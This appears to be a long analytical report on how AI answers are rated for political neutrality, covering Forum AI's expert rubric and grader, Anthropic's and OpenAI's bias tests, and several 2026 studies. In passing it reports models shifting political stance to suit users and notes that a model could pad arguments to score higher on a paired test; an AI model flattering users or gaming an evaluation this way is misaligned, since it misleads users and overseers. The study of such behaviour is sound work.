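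Once the rules are fixed, the specialists label answers without seeing one another's verdicts. If they disagree, a senior expert adjudicates. The final verdict is the gold label, which the company treats as correct. Some disputes involve more than a misread rule, and Goldfarb and colleagues call these "reasonable pluralism." A larger group of experts considers them and votes if it can't agree.

Finally, engineers fit an AI grader to the gold labels. They run a language model with a version of the rules, find where its verdicts differ from the experts', and revise its instructions with help from an AI coding agent. Only the grader changes at this stage. The neutrality grader runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company fits the grader on one set of labeled answers, the validation set, and checks it on a separate test set.

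### One subject, five kinds of prompt

In the flowchart, the rater first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote, then applies the rules for that kind, and finally decides whether the answer is approximately neutral. The table applies Forum AI's published principles to five invented prompts about rent caps.

| Type of prompt | Example | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
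| Factual | How far did building permits fall after the cap? | Gives the council's 12% figure | Gives a baseless rival figure equal standing |
| Directed | Write a speech against the rent cap. | Argues against the cap | Refuses |
| Loaded | Why do greedy landlords hate the cap? | Explains their objections without accepting "greedy" | Accepts the insult, or overcorrects by defending landlords |
| Normative | Should my city cap rents? | Presents both cases and leaves the choice to the reader | Presents both cases but steers toward one |
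| Open-ended | What should I make of rent caps? | Explains where the evidence is mixed | Calls the issue "nuanced" and argues one side |

The first row borrows a general principle against false equivalence, because neither paper gives a separate rule for factual questions.

The reply that began "Rent caps are a failed policy" would fail as an answer to the normative question, but the same sentence could pass in the speech. Considering what the user wanted is better than asking only whether a text is impartial. It also makes the first step, sorting the prompt, very important, because two raters who sort it differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

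Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a pair of prompts where this matters: "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy." ChatGPT agreed with each statement and failed both times. Grok took the conservative position both times and also failed, while Claude and Gemini passed. If a rater read each prompt as a request to argue for the statement, ChatGPT would have done what the rules for directed prompts require. Forum AI's reading is more natural, because neither prompt asks for an argument, but many real prompts are just as short. The company doesn't report how often its experts agreed on the type of prompt.

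Some of its other examples should be easy for raters of any party to judge. In one, ChatGPT said it wouldn't call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case." A harder example is Grok's statement that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gap between men and women entering technology jobs. Whether that is one-sided depends partly on what the research supports. An expert who thinks the evidence is strong could see a demand for balance as false equivalence, while one who thinks it is weak could see Grok's answer as opinion presented as fact.

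### How far the experts agreed

An answer that fails goes through a second flowchart, which labels it left-leaning, right-leaning or without a clear lean. Forum AI's experts also checked individual factual claims and rated the sources cited in the answers. The table gives the experts' alphas, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judgment | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.82 [0.76, 0.87] | 0.83 [0.76, 0.89] |
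| State-controlled outlet | 0.93 [0.80, 1.00] | 0.69 [0.52, 0.83] |
| Neutrality | 0.79 [0.66, 0.90] | 0.72 [0.60, 0.83] |
| Political lean | 0.68 [0.55, 0.80] | 0.65 [0.51, 0.78] |
| Factual claim | 0.47 [0.36, 0.58] | 0.39 [0.26, 0.51] |

Forum AI set itself a minimum alpha of 0.67, essentially the same as Krippendorff's. On the test set, the experts' agreement on neutrality was above that minimum and their agreement on political lean was just below it, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. The neutrality alpha of 0.72 means that the two experts disagreed about neutrality on roughly 21 of the 159 test answers.

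#### Why did they agree less about facts?

Experts disagreed even about facts, which should be easier to agree on than fairness because a rater can look them up. Wilde and colleagues read the experts' written reasons and concluded that most of these disputes were about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly criticize the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. Two experts can know the same facts and still disagree on whether the evidence supports "most."

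The instructions were supposed to prevent this by telling raters to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true if it was ambiguous. But experts can read "clearly" strictly or leniently. If a difference in strictness is the main cause, one expert should have called many more claims false than the other did, just as the linguist in the Brazilian news study labeled far more sentences biased than the computer scientist did. Forum AI could show whether this happened by publishing how many claims each expert called false.

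Strictness is only part of the explanation. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI grader had called false and the experts had called true. The grader was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of them. One answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. An expert who calls that claim true has probably missed something. Checking facts also requires searching for evidence, and two people may find different evidence, whereas neutrality raters mostly work from the text in front of them.

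The mix of items also widened the gap. Only 20% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, while about 62% of the answers in the neutrality test failed. An alpha of 0.39 with a 20–80 split means the experts agreed on about 80% of the claims. With the neutrality test's mix, the same rate of agreement would have given an alpha of nearly 0.6. So more than half of the difference between 0.39 and 0.72 may come from the mix of items rather than the difficulty of the judgments.

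### What two raters can show

The interval for neutrality runs from 0.60 to 0.83. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the true alpha has about a one-in-five chance of being below Krippendorff's minimum and less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 0.80.

Even this interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of experts. Forum AI calculated it by resampling the answers, so it covers only the chance variation in which answers were in the test. Goldfarb and colleagues say that two experts labeled the neutrality answers, and another pair might have scored 0.5 or 0.85.

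Experts can differ widely in this way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. On how well the answers set boundaries, one expert gave 332 of 360 answers a score of 2, while another spread the same answers over 3, 4 and 5. Each expert applied a consistent standard. A study that hired only the two most similar experts would have reported much better agreement than one that hired the two most different.

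#### A sample with more failures than usual

Forum AI deliberately included more of the rare categories in its tests than ordinary output contains, which is good practice. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows what can happen otherwise. AI graders agreed more than 90% of the time on whether research plans were free of ethical problems, but their kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were sound.

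However, the alpha of 0.72 describes the enriched sample. Apparently 99 of its 159 answers failed neutrality, since every answer that failed went on to the test of political lean, which had 99 answers. When the company later ran its grader on four chatbots, only about 22% of answers failed. If the experts' disagreements were spread evenly over passing and failing answers, their alpha on ordinary output would be about 0.65. It would be about 0.45 if all the disagreements were over answers that the senior expert eventually passed, and about 0.84 if all were over answers that eventually failed. Forum AI has the counts that would narrow this range but hasn't published them.

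#### One hundred answers or three hundred?

The two papers also give different sizes for the validation set. Wilde and colleagues describe about 300 answers labeled for neutrality, and Goldfarb and colleagues about 100. Both report the same alpha and the same interval, 0.66 to 0.90. Cohen's approximation gives an interval about 0.25 wide for 100 answers and about 0.14 wide for 300, so the published interval, which is 0.24 wide, fits the smaller number. Perhaps two experts rated 100 of the answers and one expert rated the others. If so, most of the gold labels used to fit the grader would be one person's opinion. Both papers put the test set at about 160 answers.

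### How much agreement comes from the rules?

In an experiment for *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups of 20. One group gave their personal views, one received a short definition of hate speech, and one received detailed guidelines.

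| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Because the instructions were assigned at random, the jump to 0.78 came from the guidelines and not from better raters. Members of the third group set aside their own definitions and applied someone else's, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they identified hatred more accurately. A short definition did not help, which suggests that most of the improvement came from rules for particular cases.

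The numbers don't carry over directly to Forum AI, because these people were judging hate speech rather than political neutrality and weren't senior specialists. But Forum AI also asks its experts whether an answer follows the rules, not whether they personally find it biased. A large part of its 0.72 probably comes from the flowchart, and the company could measure how much by having similar experts rate the same answers without it.

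Its own comparison of AI graders supports the same conclusion. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to invent their own systems for rating sources, without seeing the experts' rules or labels. In identifying bad sources, the grader with the rules agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the two agents. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that expert reasoning contains something a capable model can't supply by itself. That may be true, but the experts counted all commercial content as bad, and the agents couldn't have known that without seeing the definition. The test shows that the rules give a grader information it otherwise lacks, but arbitrary rules would do that too. Goldfarb and colleagues didn't run this comparison for neutrality.

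Shared rules can still be useful. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so outsiders can dispute it. Suppose a rival company required even a commissioned speech to mention the other side. Its experts could also reach 0.72 while failing every one-sided speech that Forum AI passes. Readers could compare the two rules and decide which they preferred.

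Forum AI gives up much of this advantage by keeping its full flowcharts proprietary. A critic can read that normative questions need balance "without steering," but can't see the test for whether an answer steers. Forum AI does admit that reasonable people can disagree about where it draws the line.

Forum AI could reveal more without publishing everything. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that raters in most projects don't record which guideline led them to each label, and proposes that they should. If two experts both failed the rent reply, one for its opening sentence and the other for omitting tenants, their matching verdicts would hide a disagreement about what was wrong. Forum AI already collects written reasons, so it could check how often its experts failed an answer under the same rule.

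### Would another panel set the same targets?

Goldfarb and colleagues say it "remains open" whether another equally qualified panel would produce materially different gold labels, and they make testing this a priority. The agreement scores can't settle the question, because the new raters in the test used the first panel's rules.

A proper test of whether the choice of panel matters would start by interviewing a second group of senior experts. A separate team would write rules from those interviews, and new specialists would apply them to the same 159 answers. The choice of panel would matter little if the two sets of gold labels matched about as well as two raters within one panel do. A much weaker match would mean that NewsBench measures one panel's policy.

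The company guards against an idiosyncratic panel mainly by choosing experts with different outlooks. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that an evaluation fails by its own standard if people think its experts represent one camp, and that a varied panel is more likely to produce rules that different camps share. This argument is good for the stage at which experts write the rules, because a conservative and a liberal who must both accept a rule about loaded questions will each test it on the other side's favorite phrases.

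Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives less weight to balance. It says that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding dispassionate thinkers, and that experts with public reputations have a strong reason to stay independent. But a reputation can also tie an expert to a party or a school of thought. The papers identify the specialists who did the labeling only by profession, such as a political economist at a think tank. They don't report the politics of the two neutrality raters, so readers can't tell whether the 0.72 agreement is between people with opposing political views or similar ones.

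AllSides, which rates the slant of news outlets, publishes more about its reviewers. Two reviewers on the left, two in the center and two on the right rated *The Bulwark*, an American political site. One left-wing and one centrist reviewer rated it "Lean Left" on average, and the other four rated it "Left." Six people are a small panel, but a reader can see that they agreed on the direction of the slant, disagreed about its degree, and didn't split strictly by political leaning.

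It is also unclear whether experience alone teaches experts to judge neutrality. In making the case for expertise, Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field has regular patterns and experts get feedback on their mistakes. A doctor eventually learns whether a diagnosis was right. An editor who passes a slanted article may get complaints, but partisans complain about balanced articles too. Experts on a subject will still notice errors and omissions that other people miss.

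#### When the experts remain divided

Adjudication, like the majority votes in BABE, gives a close case the same kind of label as a clear one. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* says that in hard cases the grader's verdict may be "one defensible position among several."

Some medical panels can report disagreement as a finding instead of having to reach a verdict. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes a method developed by the RAND Corporation, in which experts rate a medical procedure from 1 to 9. Under one of RAND's definitions, the panel disagrees if at least one expert gives a score of 1 to 3 and another gives 7 to 9. An impartiality panel could likewise report, for example, that 70% of answers passed, 15% failed and 15% divided the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark ambiguous answers instead of forcing each into a single label.

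### What the AI grader's score means

Wilde and colleagues report that the neutrality grader has a weighted F1 of 0.86 against the gold labels. F1 combines two measures. For the verdict "fail," precision is the share of the grader's failures that the experts also failed, and recall is the share of the experts' failures that the grader caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A grader that fails every answer has perfect recall for "fail" but poor precision, which lowers its F1 score. The weighted score averages the F1 scores for "fail" and "pass," weighting each by the number of answers with that gold label.

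The papers don't give the underlying counts, but if 99 of the 159 answers failed, very few combinations fit the published scores. This is one of them:

| | Grader: fail | Grader: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label: fail | 88 | 11 |
| Gold label: pass | 11 | 49 |

The grader's F1 score is 0.89 for "fail" and 0.82 for "pass," with a weighted average of 0.86. Kappa is about 0.71, so the grader matches the gold labels roughly as well as the two experts matched each other, which is a good result for a machine applying rules this subtle.

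It is less reassuring when most answers are sound, because the answers the grader fails by mistake can then outnumber the real failures. In these counts, the grader fails 11 of the 60 answers that the experts passed, or 18%. The other combinations of counts that fit give 18% or 20%.

### Four chatbots in May 2026

In May 2026 Forum AI put 3,135 prompts to four chatbots, with web search available, and had its AI graders rate the answers.

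| Model | Passed neutrality | Left–right balance of failures | No false claims | Source score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 times more left | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 times more left | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 15.5 times more left | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 times more right | 57.1% | 73.7 |

The grader failed 17.0% of Gemini's answers and 17.8% of Claude's, both below the 18% of sound answers it apparently failed in the test. If it was equally harsh in May, the experts might have passed nearly all the Gemini and Claude answers it failed. The 18% is a rough estimate from sixty answers, and the true error rate could be as low as 11%. Even then, more than half of Gemini's and Claude's failures would be the grader's mistakes. The rate could be lower still if the sound answers in the test set were unusually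 hard to judge.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the pass rates, because a grader that is equally harsh on all four can't create a 13-point gap between Gemini and Grok. The failures also lean too heavily in one direction to be random error, though a consistent tilt in the rules or the grader could explain this. The ratios leave out failures with no clear lean, and Wilde and colleagues don't say how many there were.

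Grok has come out as left-leaning under other methods. Respondents in the original 2025 survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, and The Decoder reports that Grok leaned left more often than not in *The Washington Post*'s test. The studies used different questions and answer lengths, and the survey covered earlier models, so the conflict doesn't show that Forum AI's experts were wrong. But their finding that Grok leans right is specific to the prompts and rules they used.

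Forum AI claimed more in its publicity than in its papers. It called the answers "expert-judged," although AI graders had judged them. It also cited 86% agreement with its experts, which fits the results for neutrality but not for factual claims, where the weighted F1 is 0.75. The most widely reported result, repeated in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), was that 90% of answers about elections failed. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or sources, so a balanced answer with one bad citation would count as a failure.

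An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in the Star said the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. Forum AI sensibly keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. But it replaces about 500 prompts every month, and it could release the old ones with the answers, each expert's verdict and the grader's verdict.

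## AI graders of political even-handedness checked against human raters

Forum AI fitted its neutrality grader to its experts' verdicts and published how closely the two matched. Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI graders to test models for political bias, but neither company's account of its test includes a measure of how closely the graders matched human raters. Anthropic reports how often its AI graders agreed with one another and, separately, how often some human raters agreed with one another. OpenAI gives no human figures. Three academic studies from 2026 compared automatic ratings with human ones, with mixed results.

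### Anthropic's opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in American politics and covers nine types of task, including arguments, persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories.

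An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and compares how helpful they are. It considers evidence and persuasiveness if the user wanted an argument, originality if they wanted a story, and accuracy and clarity if they wanted an explanation. Its options are that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical report on the test, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

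A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other should fail on even-handedness. Two other measures record whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to help. Refusals need their own measure because a model that declined every political request would treat both sides alike.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic acknowledges that the top four are too close to rank. GPT-5's score is harder to interpret because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but ran Claude, Grok and Llama with theirs. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can change the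 results appreciably.

Models acknowledged opposing views much less often. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama was only 4 points behind Sonnet on this measure but 28 points behind on even-handedness, so the two measures detect different faults.

In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure improvement, though the test can still detect if a model becomes much worse.

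### What pairing solves and what it assumes

An ordinary impartiality rating requires some idea of what a neutral answer looks like. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are political positions too. Groseclose and Milyo had this problem when they used the middle of Congress as their standard. Paired prompts avoid it, because the grader only has to compare two answers. A supporter and an opponent of rent caps can probably agree that one essay has four good arguments and the other has two weak ones, even though they may never agree on what a fair answer would be.

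The test assumes that the two prompts in a pair are equivalent, so a fair model would answer both equally well. Suppose one prompt asks for research showing that rent caps reduce construction, and the other asks for research showing that they increase it. If twenty good studies supported one side and two supported the other, an accurate model would give a fuller answer to the prompt with more evidence behind it, and the grader might call the pair uneven. A model that padded the weaker case could score higher. The assumption is safer for persuasive essays about questions of value.

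Comparing paired answers also misses faults that both answers share. ChatGPT agreed with both of Forum AI's opposing statements about voter ID laws. A paired comparison would probably pass it, but Forum AI's rules count this as two failures.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 61 templates for scenarios about violations of international law and swapped only the countries' names. In one scenario, Russia bombs an apartment building and kills 106 Ukrainian civilians, and the paired version reverses the countries. The researchers asked seven models to classify the act, rate its severity or argue for one side, which produced 5,600 pairs of answers. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the unevenness of each pair from 0 to 15. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional countries and peaceful neighbors.

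But even these prompts were not fully equivalent for a model that had learned some history. In 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries, for instance by objecting that the events had not happened. When the prompt told the model to accept the stated facts, its average unevenness fell by about 1.1 points from 4.96, so some of its apparent favoritism came from how plausible it found each version. Abboud and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the difference harmless, since users still get a different analysis depending on which country they ask about.

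They also measured how much two answers differ when nothing important has changed. On the conflict and tension scenarios, rewording only the opening line of the prompt produced an average score of 2.5, compared with 3.8 when the countries were swapped. So about two-thirds of the measured unevenness had nothing to do with the countries. Anthropic reports no baseline of this kind, although its "similarly helpful" option allows for small differences.

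### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores one answer at a time. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

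- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user didn't ask for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's AI grader gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is informative only in comparison with other scores on the same test.

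Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. That comparison also depends on the liberal and conservative questions being equivalent. A charged liberal question about the border refers to "racist border militarization" and children dying, while its conservative counterpart says the country is "being invaded" and asks about using the military. People could reasonably disagree about which is more extreme. In another set, the milder liberal question is about reproductive choices and the milder conservative one is about the media's attitude to young mothers. The difference in effect could come from the models or from how OpenAI wrote the questions.

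OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, that rate could be nearly 1%. With so few answers flagged, there can't be many false alarms, but the grader could have missed many biased answers. To find them, people would have to read a sample of the political answers that the grader passed.

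OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader while it revised the grading instructions. Its post includes no comparison with human raters, so readers can't tell whether people would give scores similar to the grader's, or whether they would agree with one another about something as subjective as unequal coverage.

### What 92% and 85% agreement mean

Anthropic compared how its AI graders judged the tested models' answers to 250 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters agreed on only 85% in what Anthropic calls "a similar pairwise evaluation", from which it concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people. The blog post and the technical report give the same three figures, but both omit who the human raters were, how many took part, how many pairs they judged and how many they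 found uneven.

These percentages can't be compared with an alpha value because they include chance matches, which are frequent when most pairs are even-handed. The technical report also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and can be compared with alpha. Kappa is 0.55 for the graders that agreed on 92% of verdicts and 0.76 for those that agreed on 94%. Forum AI's two experts agreed on only about 87% of answers, but their alpha was 0.72, well above 0.55, because failing answers were common in their sample.

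If Claude and GPT-5 were equally strict, a kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement means that each called about 10% of pairs uneven and GPT-5 agreed on roughly 60% of the pairs Claude called uneven. This level of agreement is respectable, but the two graders would still give a developer noticeably different lists of biased answers.

The human figure could have many interpretations. The table shows the kappa for each level of agreement when two equally strict raters choose "even" or "uneven".

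| Pairs each rater calls uneven | Kappa at 85% agreement | Kappa at 92% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 15% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The human raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict if their mix of pairs was like the AI graders' mix. But if they called 30% or more of their pairs uneven, their chance-corrected agreement was higher than that between Claude and GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledges that uneven pairs were rare and suggests human agreement as a better benchmark than raw percentages or kappa. That would be sensible if people had rated the same pairs, but the word "similar" doesn't establish that they did.

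The more important omission is a figure for how often the grader agrees with people. Two AI graders can agree with each other 92% of the time, and two people 85% of the time, even if the AI graders agree with people far less often.

The two companies' models also applied the grading instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude's and GPT-5's results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex or one answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude's grading seems closer to the instructions, which mention persuasiveness, but Llama 4's score of 66% still depends partly on the choice of grader.

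Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave to whole models. The even-handedness scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. If this covers only the six models in the main results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.98, so it is weak evidence that another company's grader would rank the models the same way.

### Two people and fifty pairs of answers

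To check their AI graders against people, Abboud and colleagues had two master's students in language technology score 50 of the *Poli-Bias* answer pairs without seeing any AI verdicts. The students rated each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of unevenness, including loaded language, how serious the harm was made to seem, and how blame was assigned. The AI graders, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7, used the same scale. The table gives a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

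| Comparison | All 50 pairs | The 25 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Between Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Between GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Both graders agreed with each person less than the two people agreed with each other. Claude's agreement was 0.54 with one person and 0.46 with the other, and GLM-4.7's was 0.39 and 0.28. But the researchers had chosen half of the pairs because the two graders disagreed about them most, which made that half unusually hard for the graders. Claude's agreement with the people fell to 0.24 on that half, while the people's agreement with each other was still 0.67.

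The random half is a better guide to ordinary performance, and Claude came fairly close to the human level on it. But with only 25 pairs, the interval around Claude's 0.69 is wide (0.34 to 0.81), so Claude could be nearly as good as a second person or much worse. The human benchmark also comes from two students with similar training, and people with a background in international law might have judged the legal arguments differently.

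Part of the disagreement was about strictness. On the 0-to-3 scales, Claude scored answers about a third of a point lower than the human raters did on average, and GLM-4.7 scored them about half a point higher. The two graders still ranked the seven models almost identically (rank correlation 0.93).

Hiding the AI verdicts was important. In an earlier exercise, 20 people reviewed scores from a previous version of the Claude grader and accepted 80.6% of them. Because the reviewers had seen the grader's verdicts, the researchers used the results to improve its instructions but not as evidence that it was right. The EBU's checks on its journalists' ratings had the same weakness.

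### One step apart on a five-point scale

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position a model presents as neutral changes with the language of the prompt. They had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. A statistical classifier then measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. Humans checked the output of this classifier, not of an AI grader.

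Two people rated 95 of the English passages from −2 (clearly opposes the position) to +2 (clearly supports it). They gave the same rating to 62.1% and were within one step of each other on 89.5%. Their alpha was 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum.

The 89.5% agreement within one step is less impressive than it sounds, because each person rated only five or six passages as opposing the position, so most ratings were 0, +1 or +2. Two people choosing evenly at random among those three ratings would be within one step of each other 78% of the time. One step can also be the difference between calling a passage neutral and calling it slanted, which is the distinction an impartiality rating is meant to make. Amayuelas and colleagues describe the disagreements as almost entirely one-step differences, but their percentages imply that 10 of the 36 were larger.

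The correlation between the classifier's scores and each English rater's was about 0.36, compared with 0.64 between the two raters. When scores were averaged by topic, the classifier's correlation with each rater rose to about 0.7. The researchers sensibly base their conclusions on averages and make no claims about single passages.

The team measured even-handedness separately, using an AI grader with instructions adapted from Anthropic's. They acknowledge that nobody has checked this grader against human raters. They tried three candidate graders on the same 2,419 pairs of answers, with the same instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed, so Gemini found about five times as many failures. The two agreed on roughly 88% of pairs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

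The highest kappa, 0.61, was between GPT-5.4-mini and Cohere's Command-A. Selecting the two graders that agreed most would have kept this pair, but the researchers trusted them least and rejected both. Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other graders did. GPT-5.4-mini tended to pass pairs in which the model argued one side as requested but answered the other request with disclaimers or rebuttals. The researchers examined 12 disputes between GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini by hand and sided with Gemini in 11, though this was their own judgment and not an independent test.

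### Average stance scores

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models change their political stance to suit the user. A panel of three AI graders scored answers from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated 100 of the answers from −3 to +3. The average AI score and the average human score correlated at 0.626, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.73.

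The researchers took all 100 answers from the part of the experiment where the AI graders agreed with one another least, so the graders may match the volunteers more closely elsewhere. They don't report how well the three volunteers agreed with one another, which makes the correlation hard to judge. If the volunteers were inconsistent, even an excellent grader could not have matched their average closely.

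A correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they agree. If the AI panel had placed every answer three points further to the right, the correlation would still have been 0.626. Such an error would invalidate a claim that a model is neutral, but it matters less to Fu and colleagues because they compare the same model's answers with and without information about the user. For example, when users with a conservative profile expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes testing its models with user profiles like these.

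### When graders agree because they share a bias

AI companies train their models on much of the same text and often tune them in similar ways, so two AI graders can make the same mistake for the same reason. If both treat a university study as strong evidence and an appeal to property rights as empty rhetoric, they would mark down the same essays, and their agreement, measured by kappa, would be high. The model that wrote the essays may have the same bias and produce more thorough arguments of the kind the graders reward.

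Anthropic's two Claude graders agreed with each other (kappa 0.76) more than Claude did with GPT-5 (0.55), which is consistent with this concern. Part of the difference may be technical, because Anthropic could read the option probabilities of its own models but not those of GPT-5. The models that Wessel and colleagues tested on news articles also agreed more with each other than with people.

Abboud and colleagues tested their grader, Claude, for bias by hiding the countries' names from it. Its scores for how uneven the answers were barely changed, but its verdicts on which country they favored did. Among pairs in which it named a favored side, the share favoring Israel fell from 78% to 50%, and the share favoring the United States fell from 79% to 54%. The researchers can't tell whether the original verdicts reflected a prior view of these countries or legitimate use of facts that the masking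 removed. Agreement from a second grader would not rule out bias, since both graders could hold the same view.

Human raters share biases too, so a useful check would have liberals and conservatives rate the same paired answers, then compare the AI grader with each group. If the grader's agreement was 0.7 with liberals and 0.3 with conservatives, its high agreement with another AI grader would not show that it was impartial. None of the human checks described here reports the raters' politics. A developer that trained a model on the grader's scores would risk copying any bias into the model.

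### What the US government asks vendors to show

Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations.

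In its December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to write these principles into contracts. It asks vendors for documentation about the model, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems. Agencies can also ask for more detail, including the results of bias evaluations. Neither the order nor the guidance requires vendors to show that human raters agree with one another or with an AI grader, so a vendor could offer a 95% score from its own model as evidence of neutrality without having asked anyone to rate the answers.

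## Impartiality ratings as a training signal

Most organizations that collect impartiality ratings want to evaluate a finished model. A developer can also use the ratings to train a model to write answers that score well. One careless rating among thousands has almost no effect on this training, but a mistake that most raters share can become part of how the model writes about politics.

### From ratings to a reward

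Training usually starts with raters choosing the more impartial of two answers to the same question. Ratings on a scale can also supply such comparisons, because an answer with no issues ranks above an answer with some. The BBC had one journalist rate four assistants' answers to each question, which would yield up to six comparisons per question.

The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, *r*. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry formula. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

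P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 90% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is the log-odds, ln(0.90 / 0.10), or 2.20.

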